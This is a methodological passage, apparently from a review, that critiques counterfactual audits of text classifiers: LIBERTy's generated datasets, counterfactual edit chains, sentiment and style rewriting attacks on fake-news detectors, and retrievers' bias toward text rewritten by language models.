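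This is a strong argument against raw comparisons, but it doesn't show that a language model's variants are good enough. That depends on the assumption that ε averages zero, which fails if the generator's unintended edits tend to shift the score in one direction. Suppose change A truly raises the score by 0.20 and change B by 0.15, but the generator also tidies the text whenever it makes change B, which adds another 0.10. The estimates are then 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B, so B wrongly appears to have the larger effect.

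### Building a world in which the counterfactual exists

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid human references by generating the original texts themselves. Because they know everything that went into a text, they can change one property, work out what else would have changed, and generate the text again to produce a structural counterfactual. They built three datasets: interviews with nurses about the risk of workplace violence, forum posts by patients with one of three diseases, and personal statements by job applicants. Each dataset has roughly 900 to 1,300 pairs of texts, and the texts average more than 300 words.

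The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a causal graph, with arrows from each property to the properties it influences, and write an equation for each property. In the applicant dataset, most equations add up the influences, add random noise and round the result to a whole number.
2. Draw the noise at random, calculate all the properties and record everything.
3. Choose a persona and a template. For a job applicant, the persona includes a motive for the career, a skill and a family anecdote. The template is an outline based on a real personal statement. GPT-4o then writes the text from the properties, the persona and the template, at a temperature of zero.
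4. Change one property and recalculate everything that depends on it, with the same noise as before.
5. Have GPT-4o write the text again from the new properties, with the same persona, template and temperature.

Setting the temperature to zero matters because it removes random word choices, which nobody can record and reuse. With them, two prompts that differ in one property may produce entirely different stories. At zero, however, GPT-4o tends to write the same bland text repeatedly. The personas and templates restore some variety, and keeping them fixed within a pair gives both texts the same basic story.

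The applicant dataset shows how one change affects other variables. For example, the equations code a Black woman aged between 45 and 55 as race 0, age group 2 and gender 0. A man's gender is coded as 1. For simplicity, we set all the noise terms to their average values.

| Property | Equation before rounding | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + 0.35 | 1.15, so 1 (bachelor's) | 1.55, so 2 (master's) |
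| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + 0.25 | 1.20, so 1 (medium) | 1.65, so 2 (high) |
| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education | 1.30, so 1 (6–10 years) | 1.60, so 2 (11–25 years) |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status − 0.35 | 0.15, so 0 (no) | 0.65, so 1 (yes) |
| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) | 0.30, so 0 (no) | 0.60, so 1 (yes) |
| Quality | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) | 0.60, so 1 (potential hire) | 1.80, so 2 (recommended) |

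Gender appears only in the equation for education, yet changing it raises every other value in the table. So the new statement describes a man with a master's degree, more experience, volunteer work and certificates. Someone editing the original would probably just replace "woman" with "man".

Toker and colleagues argue that a test of explanation methods doesn't need a realistic world as long as the effect of each change on the classifier is known. They don't claim that these equations describe the real labour market.

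### The ranking reverses

Matching did better than rewriting on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro edit the original texts, then compared its variants with several kinds of matching. They tested five classifiers, three trained on the generated texts (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen2.5 1.5B) and two given only instructions (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o). They measured each method's error and how often it correctly identified which of two changes to a text has the larger effect on the probability of each label. A perfect method would score 1 on this ordering measure. The table shows their results beside the single-text errors on CEBaB.

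| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy | Ordering on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written variants, no examples | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted properties | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general similarity of text | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict the label | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The last row, like the first, is surprising. On CEBaB, matching with an encoder trained to predict the star rating was no better than choosing a random review with the new opinion, possibly because such an encoder finds reviews with a similar rating, which hides the effect of the change. But the same kind of encoder gave the best results on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues think training on the task helped it find more relevant matches, although the CEBaB encoder was also trained on its task.

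Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal of the first row to the human references. When people and language models both edit a text as little as possible, their edits resemble each other, so a model scores better on CEBaB by imitating human editors. Gat and colleagues' own results support this, since the best generator in their test was T5, a small model trained directly on human edits. CEBaB also assumes that none of the four opinions influences another. Changing the opinion of the service therefore never requires changing the opinion of the food, and a generator cannot lose points for missing such a link.

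Generators sometimes fail to change other details that an edit would affect. Gat and colleagues gave GPT-4 a post by a patient with a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. They asked for a weaker cough and pointed out that a cough could affect the throat. In one of the two published rewrites, the throat became only slightly sore, but in the other it stayed about as painful as before. GPT-4 had no data on how often a milder cough goes with a milder sore throat in the population of interest, whereas LIBERTy's equations specify such relationships exactly.

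### What else could explain the reversal

Overlooked consequences can't fully explain the variants' errors, because the variants had their highest error (0.67) and lowest ordering score (0.36) on the disease dataset, which has the fewest consequences to overlook. Five of its seven symptoms influence no other symptom, so a counterfactual that removes one of them should leave the rest alone. Matching on predicted properties also beat the variants on all three datasets, even though it makes the same mistake as a minimal edit by looking for a text in which all the other properties are unchanged, including those that should have changed.

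Part of the answer may be that LIBERTy's reference texts contain off-target changes of their own. One published pair is meant to differ only in a digital marketer's socioeconomic background, which changes from low to medium. The original statement says the applicant "persevered" despite her background. The regenerated one drops this and adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement, and that she has "a proven track record". These changes don't follow from the causal graph, but they could all affect a score for applicant quality. Setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero makes its output repeatable, but a small change in the prompt can still alter the whole text.

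The results for Llama 3.1 suggest that this kind of noise matters. Toker and colleagues measured each classifier's sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in its probabilities. In the nurse interviews, Llama's sensitivity was between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven properties, from race to years of service. It would be odd for such different properties to matter equally. A simpler explanation is that the new wording caused most of the changes in Llama's probabilities. A paraphrase baseline could have shown this, and an auditor could build one by regenerating each text from unchanged properties with a slightly reworded prompt.

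Noise in the references would also lower the ordering score of careful edits. On the disease posts, the variants scored only 0.10 for Llama, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This probably happened because many small edits left Llama's output unchanged, so the estimated effects were tied, while the regenerated texts produced differences in one direction or the other. A method that correctly finds no effect may therefore score lower than one that guesses.

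Matching has other advantages in this test. Its candidates come from the same generator as the reference texts and use the same kinds of personas and templates. This is partly fair, since an auditor of real reviews can also search among real reviews. However, the auditor would rarely have a collection that varies as systematically as one drawn from equations.

The winning encoder was also a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label, and so was one of the classifiers under test. The advantage of matching was largest for that classifier and smallest for GPT-4o:

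| Classifier | Error of variants | Error of matching with the trained encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

For GPT-4o's judgements of job applicants, the variants had a lower error than matching (0.43 against 0.50), the reverse of the overall averages, although matching was still slightly better at ordering (0.65 against 0.60). An auditor of a large general-purpose model therefore has less reason to abandon rewriting than those averages suggest.

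The choice of instruction made a smaller difference. Toker and colleagues tried four instructions on the job applicants. They describe the one they used, which names the properties to keep and those that may change as a result, as the best. In their table, an instruction that lists all the properties did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an ordering score of 0.58 against 0.54. Using it would probably not have changed the overall result.

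The texts are also synthetic. Toker and colleagues had 13 people check a sample, and 94.2% of the intended properties were stated in the texts or could be inferred from them. For the job applicants, the figure was only 84.7%, so about one property in seven was missing or wrong. The checkers rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both texts in two parallel worlds. This rating suggests that the stories are plausible, but they could still contain invented details, such as a promotion.

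### When a minimal edit is the right text

LIBERTy's references measure the total effect of a change, including everything that follows from it. An auditor checking for discrimination usually wants the direct effect, with qualifications held fixed. In the example of the Black woman with a bachelor's degree, the auditor would need the same statement with only the signs of gender changed. A scorer that used only qualifications would give this variant the same score as the original, which is correct for a direct effect. LIBERTy would count the unchanged score as an error, because the man in the structural counterfactual has a master's degree and a higher score.

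The framework could also produce references for direct effects. Toker and colleagues would only need to change gender, keep education and the other properties at their original values, and have GPT-4o write the text again. Comparing model-written edits with those references would be a fairer test of the edits that most audits use, if the comparison also accounted for noise from regeneration.

To measure a total effect, the auditor can work out the consequences of the change from a causal model, as in LIBERTy, and put the new values in the instruction. Matching can also help if the collection comes from the population of interest, since real texts reflect how education or experience varies with gender in that population. The auditor must then match on the confounding factors but not on the consequences, because matching on those would remove the indirect effects.

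### Checking each edit before accepting it

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method for mapping how a language model gets from a text to a label. The method requires texts with many combinations of properties, including some that are rare in the original data, so the model produces them through chains of edits. Each edit is tested as the generator writes it, which is intended to make the edits more reliable.

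The toy example is a model that classifies papayas as tasty or not tasty. The model first lists concepts that help with this classification, such as softness and colour. For each text, it then records which labels each concept supports. In "Today I ate a bright orange, mushy papaya", the colour supports "tasty" and the softness supports "not tasty". The method then picks a label at random for each concept. If it picks "tasty" for softness, it prompts the model to edit the text so that the softness supports that label, without changing the colour. The model writes "Today I ate a bright orange, firm papaya."

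The model then records the concepts in the new text, and the method accepts the edit if it passes two tests:

- **Target:** the chosen concept has changed in the requested direction.
- **Side effects:** no more than one or two other concepts have changed, depending on the setting.

If φⱼ(x) is what the model records for concept j in the old text x, and x′ is the new text, the second test for an edit to concept i is

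Σ 1[φⱼ(x′) ≠ φⱼ(x)] ≤ ε, summed over every j except i

The expression in brackets is 1 if the record changed and 0 if it didn't, and ε is the limit of one or two. When an edit fails, the model is told which test the edit failed and tries again, up to five times. An accepted edit becomes the starting point for the next one. Each original text goes through 11 rounds, and in each round the model tries to edit every concept once, so a text with five concepts can produce up to 55 new texts.

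Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied this to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b on three tasks: diagnosing diseases from LIBERTy's forum posts, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and choosing the better of two answers to a Reddit question. They used the expanded data to draw a causal graph for each model and task, with a separate graph for each Reddit question. To check the graphs, they predicted each model's label from only the concepts with arrows pointing directly to it. For Gemini's diagnoses, these predictions were right 67% of the time, compared with an average of 61% for other combinations of concepts. They also tested predictions of the concepts themselves in the same way. The graph-based predictions were more accurate in all 18 combinations of model, task and target (label or concept), by 1 to 11 percentage points.

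The chains also seemed to improve the data. Simple models trained on original and edited texts together predicted labels and concepts more accurately, on average, than those trained on the originals alone. But Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues expanded the test set with the same method, which favors training data that contains the same kind of edits. As they added more edits, the graphs for Gemini and Qwen stopped changing, while those for gpt-oss continued to differ slightly.

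An auditor could adopt the two tests but would need a different judge. In Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' work, the same model writes the edits, records the concepts and produces the labels being studied, and they acknowledge that its errors can carry over from one stage to the next. The model's record of a concept is also its assessment of which label the concept supports, so an auditor who used that record to accept edits would be selecting on the outcome. A separate model could instead record whether the papaya is firm and leave the classifier to predict its taste.

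The side-effect test also checks only the listed concepts. A rewrite that corrected every typo and doubled the length would pass if softness and colour were as intended. Small changes can also build up along a chain, so the last text may have little in common with the first. The auditor should compare each text with the one before it. Late in a chain, edits that the model makes only once, such as correcting typos, should then largely cancel out, as in a double rewrite.

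Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues used LIBERTy's disease posts but don't report how close their accepted edits came to its structural counterfactuals. That comparison would show whether the two tests reduce the 0.67 error of Gemini 1.5 Pro's unchecked edits on the same dataset.

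## Audits of sentiment and style in fake-news detectors

A fake-news detector is a classifier that labels an article real or fake. The detectors in the audits below receive only the text, so they cannot check a claim against other sources and may rely on how the article sounds instead. A detector that treats emotional writing as a sign of fakery will flag honest but emotional reporting and miss a false story rewritten in a calm tone. Changing an article's tone while preserving its facts doesn't make it true or false, so an auditor can treat any label change after such a rewrite as a fault.

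### Pushing real and fake articles in opposite directions

*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2024) tested 13 detectors this way. GPT-3.5 rewrote real articles in the style of the National Enquirer, a US tabloid, and fake articles in the style of CNN. Every detector did worse on the rewritten articles. RoBERTa's F1 score, an accuracy measure explained below, fell 11 points on PolitiFact (political news), 3 on GossipCop (celebrity news) and 30 on LUN, which contrasts reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Wu and colleagues then trained their own detector, SheepDog, to give an article and its restyled versions the same label.

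Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) ran a similar audit of sentiment in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*. They instructed a language model to give each article a positive, negative or neutral sentiment without changing any facts, and not to summarise or expand it. They expected detectors to associate positive writing with real news, so they began by making the real articles negative and the fake ones positive. The table shows F1 scores before and after the rewriting.

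| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3 → 59.8 | 74.1 → 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 → 78.4 | 77.1 → 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 → 67.7 | 54.4 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.4 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 41.4 |

RoBERTa and SheepDog were trained on other articles from the same dataset. Llama and Qwen had no such training and were just asked whether an article was fake or real. Their accuracy fell by fewer points, but it was also lower to begin with.

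F1 combines two quantities. For the label "fake", precision is the share of flagged articles that really are fake, and recall is the share of fake articles that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama flagged 22 of the 45 fake articles in the original PolitiFact test set and none of the 45 real ones. Its precision for "fake" is 1, its recall is 0.49, and its F1 is 0.66. Its F1 for "real" is 0.80, and the average of the two F1 scores is the 72.7% in the table.

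Because both audits changed the real and the fake articles at the same time, in opposite directions, a fall in this average doesn't show whether the detector missed more fakes or raised more false alarms. Wu and colleagues' tests with other outlets give a hint about their own case. On LUN, replacing the National Enquirer with The Sun, a British tabloid, raised RoBERTa's F1 from 52.5 to 68.3, while replacing CNN with The New York Times changed it by only about one point. The size of the drop therefore depended far more on which tabloid the real articles imitated than on which respectable outlet the fake ones imitated.

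### Counting the flips article by article

Tahmasebi and colleagues also rewrote every test article in all three sentiments and recorded how Llama's label for each one changed. The table gives their PolitiFact counts.

| | Original | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles flagged as fake (of 45) | 0 | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Fake articles caught (of 45) | 22 | 25 | 30 | 16 |
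| Caught at first, now pass as real (of 22) | | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Missed at first, now caught (of 23) | | 7 | 10 | 4 |

(The published counts for the positive versions cover only 89 articles. The published F1 fits if the missing one is a real article that Llama still labelled real.)

Making fake articles positive did not help them get past Llama, which caught 25 of them instead of 22. The loss of accuracy in the first experiment came from false alarms on real articles that had become negative. (The counts here imply an F1 of 63.1 for that experiment, but the published figure is 67.7, so the two sets of results probably come from different runs. The published figure would mean that Llama caught even more of the positive fakes.)

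Fake articles evaded detection most often when rewritten neutrally. Llama had correctly identified 22 fake articles before rewriting. It classified 10 of them as real after the neutral rewrite, 4 after the positive one and 2 after the negative one. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake, whatever the emotion.

The figure of 10 in 22 overstates the effect of neutralising. Llama had labelled all 22 of those articles correctly, so any changed label was a new error. Random label changes would also produce some errors in this group, but they would correct some of the 23 fakes that Llama had missed. Four of those 23 did change to "fake", so the number caught fell by six. An exact paired test on the 10 to 4 split gives a p-value of 0.18, which is weak evidence by itself. Among GossipCop's 792 fake articles, Llama missed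 128 after neutralisation that it had caught before and newly caught only 62, a difference far too large to be chance.

### Tone or machine rewriting

The comparisons with the originals use single rewrites, so they mix the effect of the new sentiment with the generator's side effects. Comparing the rewrites with each other partly avoids this problem. The next table makes this comparison for GossipCop, using percentages calculated from the published counts.

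| | Original | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles flagged as fake | 20% | 51% | 54% | 20% |
| Fake articles caught | 34% | 55% | 64% | 25% |

Llama labelled the positive versions fake about 30 percentage points more often than the neutral ones. For the negative versions, the difference was 34 points for real articles and 38 for fake ones. The shift is similar for real and fake articles, so it probably has little to do with whether they are true. This is the study's best evidence that emotional tone affects Llama's answers.

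The measured effect still includes any side effects of the rewriting that differ between the versions, such as exaggerated claims in the emotional versions or quotations altered to sound negative. Tahmasebi and colleagues also do not report checking that the rewrites had the requested sentiment.

The comparison between neutralised and original articles is harder to interpret. The false-alarm rate for real GossipCop articles was 20% both before and after neutralising. Perhaps neither the calmer tone nor the rewriting affected the rate, or perhaps the calmer tone lowered it while traces of machine writing raised it by the same amount. A fourth rewrite that kept each article's original sentiment would have separated these explanations, as a paraphrase baseline does.

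SheepDog's results make the second possibility plausible. Neutralising the PolitiFact articles raised its false-alarm rate from 9% to 31% and the share of fakes it caught from 88% to 98%. On neutralised GossipCop articles, it flagged 93% of the real ones as fake, and its F1 fell from 77.1 to 39.6. SheepDog thus labelled more articles fake after neutralisation, whereas Llama labelled more of the fakes real. The claim that detectors classify neutral articles as real is based on flip counts from Llama alone, and it evidently doesn't apply to every detector. SheepDog may have reacted to signs of machine writing, a bias that the next section covers.

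Tahmasebi and colleagues tested whether their results on neutralised articles depended on the articles' starting sentiment. They took the positive, negative and neutral versions of the PolitiFact articles and had the generator neutralise them. Llama's F1 on all three sets stayed within 2 points of its F1 on the articles neutralised once, and the rates of the main flips moved by at most 2.3 points. So neutralisation gives similar overall results whatever the starting sentiment, and a second pass through the generator changes little.

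This check can't separate the effects of tone and machine rewriting, because every text in it ends up both neutral and machine-written. It resembles a double rewrite, but a true double rewrite would have returned the neutral versions to their original sentiment.

The proposed remedy, AdSent, neutralises every article before classifying it with a Llama model trained on neutralised articles. Its F1 on the neutralised PolitiFact set is 87.8, compared with 59.3 for Llama without task training. But that gain combines the benefits of training on the task and neutralising the training articles. Tahmasebi and colleagues don't compare AdSent with a Llama model trained on the original articles, which would show how much neutralisation contributes.

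### Whether a detector will learn to use sentiment

The audits above test detectors as their developers trained them. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead arrange the training data so that sentiment predicts the label, then test whether a detector learns to rely on sentiment. They do this in two ways.

One audit uses existing texts without rewriting them. It sorts them by sentiment with a classifier, then trains a detector on, for example, only negative fake stories and positive real ones. The test set contains only positive fakes and negative real stories, so a detector that has learned to use sentiment will misclassify them. For comparison, the audit trains the same kind of detector on a random sample of equal size. On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, DeBERTa, a small language model, was 89.7% accurate after training on the random sample and 31.0% accurate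 after training on the sentiment-split set.

This method avoids the side effects of a generator, but dividing texts by sentiment may also divide them by topic or length. It also leaves few texts for testing. The Pheme test set had only 29 texts, and across the 16 datasets the sentiment test sets had between 8 and 51. DeBERTa's accuracy on PolitiFact fell from 90% to 85%, a difference of one article out of 20. On GossipCop it rose from 47.6% to 57.1%, a difference of two articles out of 21. The published figures are also the best of five runs.

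A reversed test set makes a detector look worse than it would in ordinary use. In *Bot Meets Shortcut*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues applied the same method to detectors of automated social media accounts and added a balanced test set, in which sentiment was unrelated to the label. On the Twibot-20 dataset, a detector based on RoBERTa scored 68% after normal training. After training in which sentiment predicted the label, it scored 5% on the reversed test set and 52% on the balanced one. The 5% shows how thoroughly the detector had learned the misleading cue, while the 52% shows how far accuracy would fall from relying on that cue if sentiment carried no information.

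Wan and colleagues' other method uses a generator, Llama 3 8B, to rewrite every text with each value of an attribute, so the same story can appear in a positive or a negative version. The detector is trained on one pairing of attribute and label and tested on the opposite pairing. No data are lost, because every text is available in both versions. The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets.

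| Attribute tied to the label | BERT | DeBERTa | Llama 3 8B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 78.1% | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 52.6% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 56.4% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 6.4% | 56.9% |
| Choice of general rewriting prompt | 17.3% | 11.2% | 54.8% |
| Young or old author | 73.4% | 74.6% | 53.8% |

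An accuracy of 9% is far worse than guessing, so BERT had learned the pairing and applied it when it no longer held. But the row for general rewriting prompts complicates the conclusion about sentiment. These prompts asked for a paraphrase, a more convincing version or a news story based on the text, and none mentioned sentiment. Tying the label to the choice of prompt was still enough to ruin both detectors, and for DeBERTa it did more damage than sentiment did. The detectors can evidently learn to recognise which instruction produced a text, so part of the drop in the sentiment row may come from other traces of the two sentiment prompts. (The request for a news story is a poor control, since the generator often invented details to fill it out.)

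Wan and colleagues also found separate evidence that the detectors learned something about sentiment. After the rigged training, they tested DeBERTa on two ordinary sentiment datasets, and its accuracy had improved by up to 26.7% even though they had not trained it to recognise sentiment.

The small changes elsewhere in the table are weak evidence of robustness. Wan and colleagues describe detectors based on prompted language models as robust, but this test corrupts the training data, and Llama 3 was not trained on that data. Its stable accuracy is therefore little evidence about whether it reacts to sentiment, and Tahmasebi and colleagues found that a closely related model does. The result for the author's age is explained by the rewrites, which failed to change that attribute and so gave the detectors almost nothing to learn. When three experts tried to tell the "young" version of a text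 from the "old" one, their agreement with the intended answer was no better than chance.

These experiments also use the most extreme case, in which the attribute predicts the label perfectly during training. On one dataset, DeBERTa's accuracy rose sharply when Wan and colleagues added texts with the opposite pairing to its training data. The method can show that a detector can learn a cue, but an auditor has to test a particular detector to find out whether it relies on that cue.

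### Whether the labels survive the rewrite

All of these results depend on real articles staying true after the rewrite and fake ones staying false. Tahmasebi and colleagues had a misinformation expert compare 30 PolitiFact articles with their variants, ten for each sentiment. The facts were unchanged in all ten neutral variants but in only seven of the ten negative ones. Most of the failures were quotations whose content changed when the generator made them sound negative.

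A detector isn't clearly wrong to flag an article that attributes invented words to a real person, because the article is no longer fully true. But altered quotations are unlikely to explain most of the false alarms. Llama flagged 13 of the 45 negative variants of real articles. About as many, 13 or 14, would have altered facts if the rate is three in ten, but nothing shows that these are the same articles. Llama couldn't look up the quotations, and it flagged almost as many of the positive variants, which did better in the fact check.

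Ten articles per sentiment is also a small sample. If a quarter of all neutral variants contained a factual change, a sample of ten would include none of those about 6% of the time. To extend the check, Tahmasebi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether the two versions presented the same facts. Its agreement with the expert was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama was a poor choice of judge because it was also one of the detectors being tested.

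Other audits checked the facts less directly. Wan and colleagues gave three experts 100 pairs of an original and its rewrite, mixed with 100 pairs of unrelated texts, and asked whether both texts in each pair described the same fact. The experts gave the expected answer 91% of the time on average. But unrelated texts are easy to reject, and if the experts rejected all of them, they accepted an average of only about 82 of the 100 rewrites.

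Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract the main claim from one version of an article and judge whether the other version supported it. GPT-3.5 judged that it did in 86% to 89% of cases. The check covered rewrites in an objective tone, like those used to train SheepDog, but not the imitations of CNN and the National Enquirer used in the audit. GPT-3.5 had also written the rewrites it judged.

In one published example, rewriting a fake article also made it less false. The original headline says that police "BUSTED" a politician's daughter, but the story below it says she left a party before they arrived. GPT-3.5 replaced the headline with one about her activities raising concerns, and wrote that photos showed her "allegedly" smoking marijuana. These changes removed the most misleading claim and weakened another. If a detector labels the rewritten article real, the cause may be the change in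 content rather than the calmer style.

Later work makes the same assumption. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite test articles to express a named emotion, with a prompt that didn't mention preserving the facts. The variants kept their original labels. The researchers read a subset and found the main claims generally intact, but a fake-news audit needs a fuller claim-by-claim check, with separate results for real and fake articles.

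### Gossip rewritten as hard news

Newer and larger models can also wrongly flag some kinds of true story as fake more often than others. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models to judge 1,421 entertainment articles and 379 hard-news articles from GossipCop, all real. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged entertainment articles much more often than hard news. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely flagged either kind. Their low rates don't show that they can tell real articles from fake ones, since a model that called every article real would have no false alarms, and Lai tested only DeepSeek on fake articles.

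Entertainment and hard news differ in subject as well as style, so Lai tested whether style explained the gap by having DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles in a hard-news style. All four models judged both versions. The table shows the false-alarm rates for the two genres, and then the number of false alarms among the 50 pairs.

| Model | Entertainment | Hard news | 50 originals | 50 rewrites | Corrected | New errors |
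|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate rose from 22% to 32% when the articles were in the more serious style, but the increase could easily be chance. Only nine of its answers changed, with two becoming correct and seven becoming wrong. If the rewrite had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

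A rough 95% range for the change in GPT-5.2's rate runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 21. If style alone caused the gap between the genres, and the rewrite changed only style, the rate should have fallen by about 9 points, which is outside that range. This supports Lai's cautious conclusion that style alone doesn't explain GPT-5.2's suspicion. DeepSeek's range is roughly 10 points in either direction, which barely rules out a fall the size of its 10-point gap.

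However, the rewrites changed much more than style. They shortened the articles from 231 words to 139 on average and kept only about half of the named people, places and organisations. A reader could reasonably trust a story less with that much detail missing. The serious style might therefore have made GPT-5.2 less likely to treat an article as fake, while the missing details made it more likely. Lai checked ten rewrites manually and judged that nine preserved the key facts well enough for the comparison, but an article can keep its key facts and still lose the details that make it convincing. A double rewrite, which turns the short versions back into gossip, would have given two texts closer in length and detail.

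The models' stated reasons suggest that subject matter contributes to false alarms. Lai read 85 false alarms from DeepSeek and GPT-5.2, and in 35 of them the model's reason was that claims about private life were hard to verify. Rewriting a report of a celebrity's divorce in a serious style wouldn't make its claims easier to verify. The cases were not randomly chosen, though, and a model's one-sentence reason may not reflect what determined its answer.

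### Answers that change without any edit

Lai also found that DeepSeek often changed its answer when given the same article and prompt again. Lai reran the prompt, at a temperature of zero, on all 249 entertainment articles that DeepSeek had wrongly flagged as fake, and this time the model labelled 94 of them (38%) real.

The 38% applies only to articles that DeepSeek had got wrong, which were the only ones Lai reran. Such a group contains many borderline cases that happened to be misclassified the first time, so the rate can't be extended to all of DeepSeek's answers. If Lai had rerun the other 1,172 articles and the overall false-alarm rate had stayed the same, 94 of them (8%) would have changed from "real" to "fake". In total, 188 of the 1,421 answers would have changed, or about 13%.

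At that rate, we would expect rerunning 50 unedited articles to change six or seven answers. DeepSeek changed six answers in the style experiment, three in each direction, so those changes may have had nothing to do with style.

The same instability affects Lai's attempt to reduce false alarms with a new prompt, which told DeepSeek it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism. Of the 155 articles that DeepSeek flagged again in the second run, it labelled 77 real under the new prompt. Some of those labels would probably have changed under the old prompt too, although fewer than 38%, since these articles had already been flagged twice. Running the old prompt a third time would have shown how many. The equivalent check in a style audit is to run every original at least twice in the same session, including the ones the model labelled correctly.

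## Audits of machine authorship and stated source

The "source" of a text can mean the actual writer or the writer named on it. To find out whether a classifier treats machine-written text differently, an auditor needs two versions by different writers, usually a human original and a language model's rewrite. To test the effect of the named author, the auditor keeps the text identical and changes only the line that gives the name. The two effects can be opposite, since a classifier might score machine-written text higher for its style but still mark a text down when a label attributes it to a machine.

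### Fake-news detectors and machine-written articles

In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT invent fake articles from the titles and descriptions of existing ones in PolitiFact and GossipCop. They trained ten detectors, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on real articles by people, fake articles by people and fake articles by ChatGPT. They also had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles and tested the detectors on the paraphrases. The table shows the accuracy of three detectors on GossipCop.

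| Detector | Real, by people | Fake, by people | Fake, by ChatGPT | Real, paraphrased by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 80.9% | 78.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% |
| BERT (large) | 87.4% | 70.1% | 99.4% | 52.6% |
| DeBERTa (base) | 93.0% | 57.4% | 98.4% | 41.5% |

The first and last columns are the fairest to compare, because a paraphrase should tell the same story as a real article. RoBERTa wrongly flagged as fake 19% of the real articles written by people and 76% of the paraphrased ones. It also caught nearly all of ChatGPT's fakes, so it seems to have learned to recognise ChatGPT's writing rather than false stories.

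The training data explain much of this. Every machine-written article in the training set was fake, so machine style was a perfectly reliable sign of fakery, much like the cues that Wan and colleagues planted on purpose. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased real articles to the training set, RoBERTa's accuracy on such articles rose from 24.2% to 90.7%, and its accuracy on fakes by people rose from 78.0% to 84.5%. The study shows how easily a detector learns this shortcut, but not that a detector trained only on human writing would have it. It doesn't fully explain SheepDog's false alarms on neutralised articles either, since SheepDog's training included restyled versions of real articles. (AdSent avoids the mismatch in another way, because it turns every article into machine-written text before classifying it.)

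Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of originals and paraphrases from each dataset and rated the two versions almost equally for readability, authenticity and style. The average embedding similarity was 0.95. Neither check would reliably catch an altered claim, although altered claims would have to be very common to explain a drop of 57 points.

### Search systems that rank rewrites above originals

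A retrieval system ranks documents by how well they match a query. Neural retrievers score the match by comparing embeddings of the query and the documents. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages with the instruction "Please rewrite the following text". They assumed that each rewrite was relevant to the same queries as its original, and searched the originals and rewrites together.

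The retrievers tended to rank the rewrites higher, which Dai and colleagues call source bias. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduces the result. A retriever called TAS-B ranked a relevant human-written abstract first for 20.0% of the scientific queries and a relevant rewrite first for 31.7%. The preference appeared only when the retriever ranked the two versions together. When Dai and colleagues searched each version separately, TAS-B ranked a relevant abstract first slightly more often among the originals (52.7%) than among the rewrites (50.7%).

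*Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes the preference to perplexity, which is usually lower in machine-written text. The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which the retriever ANCE scored higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets. This is useful evidence because the same model rewrote every text, but temperature can affect more than perplexity.

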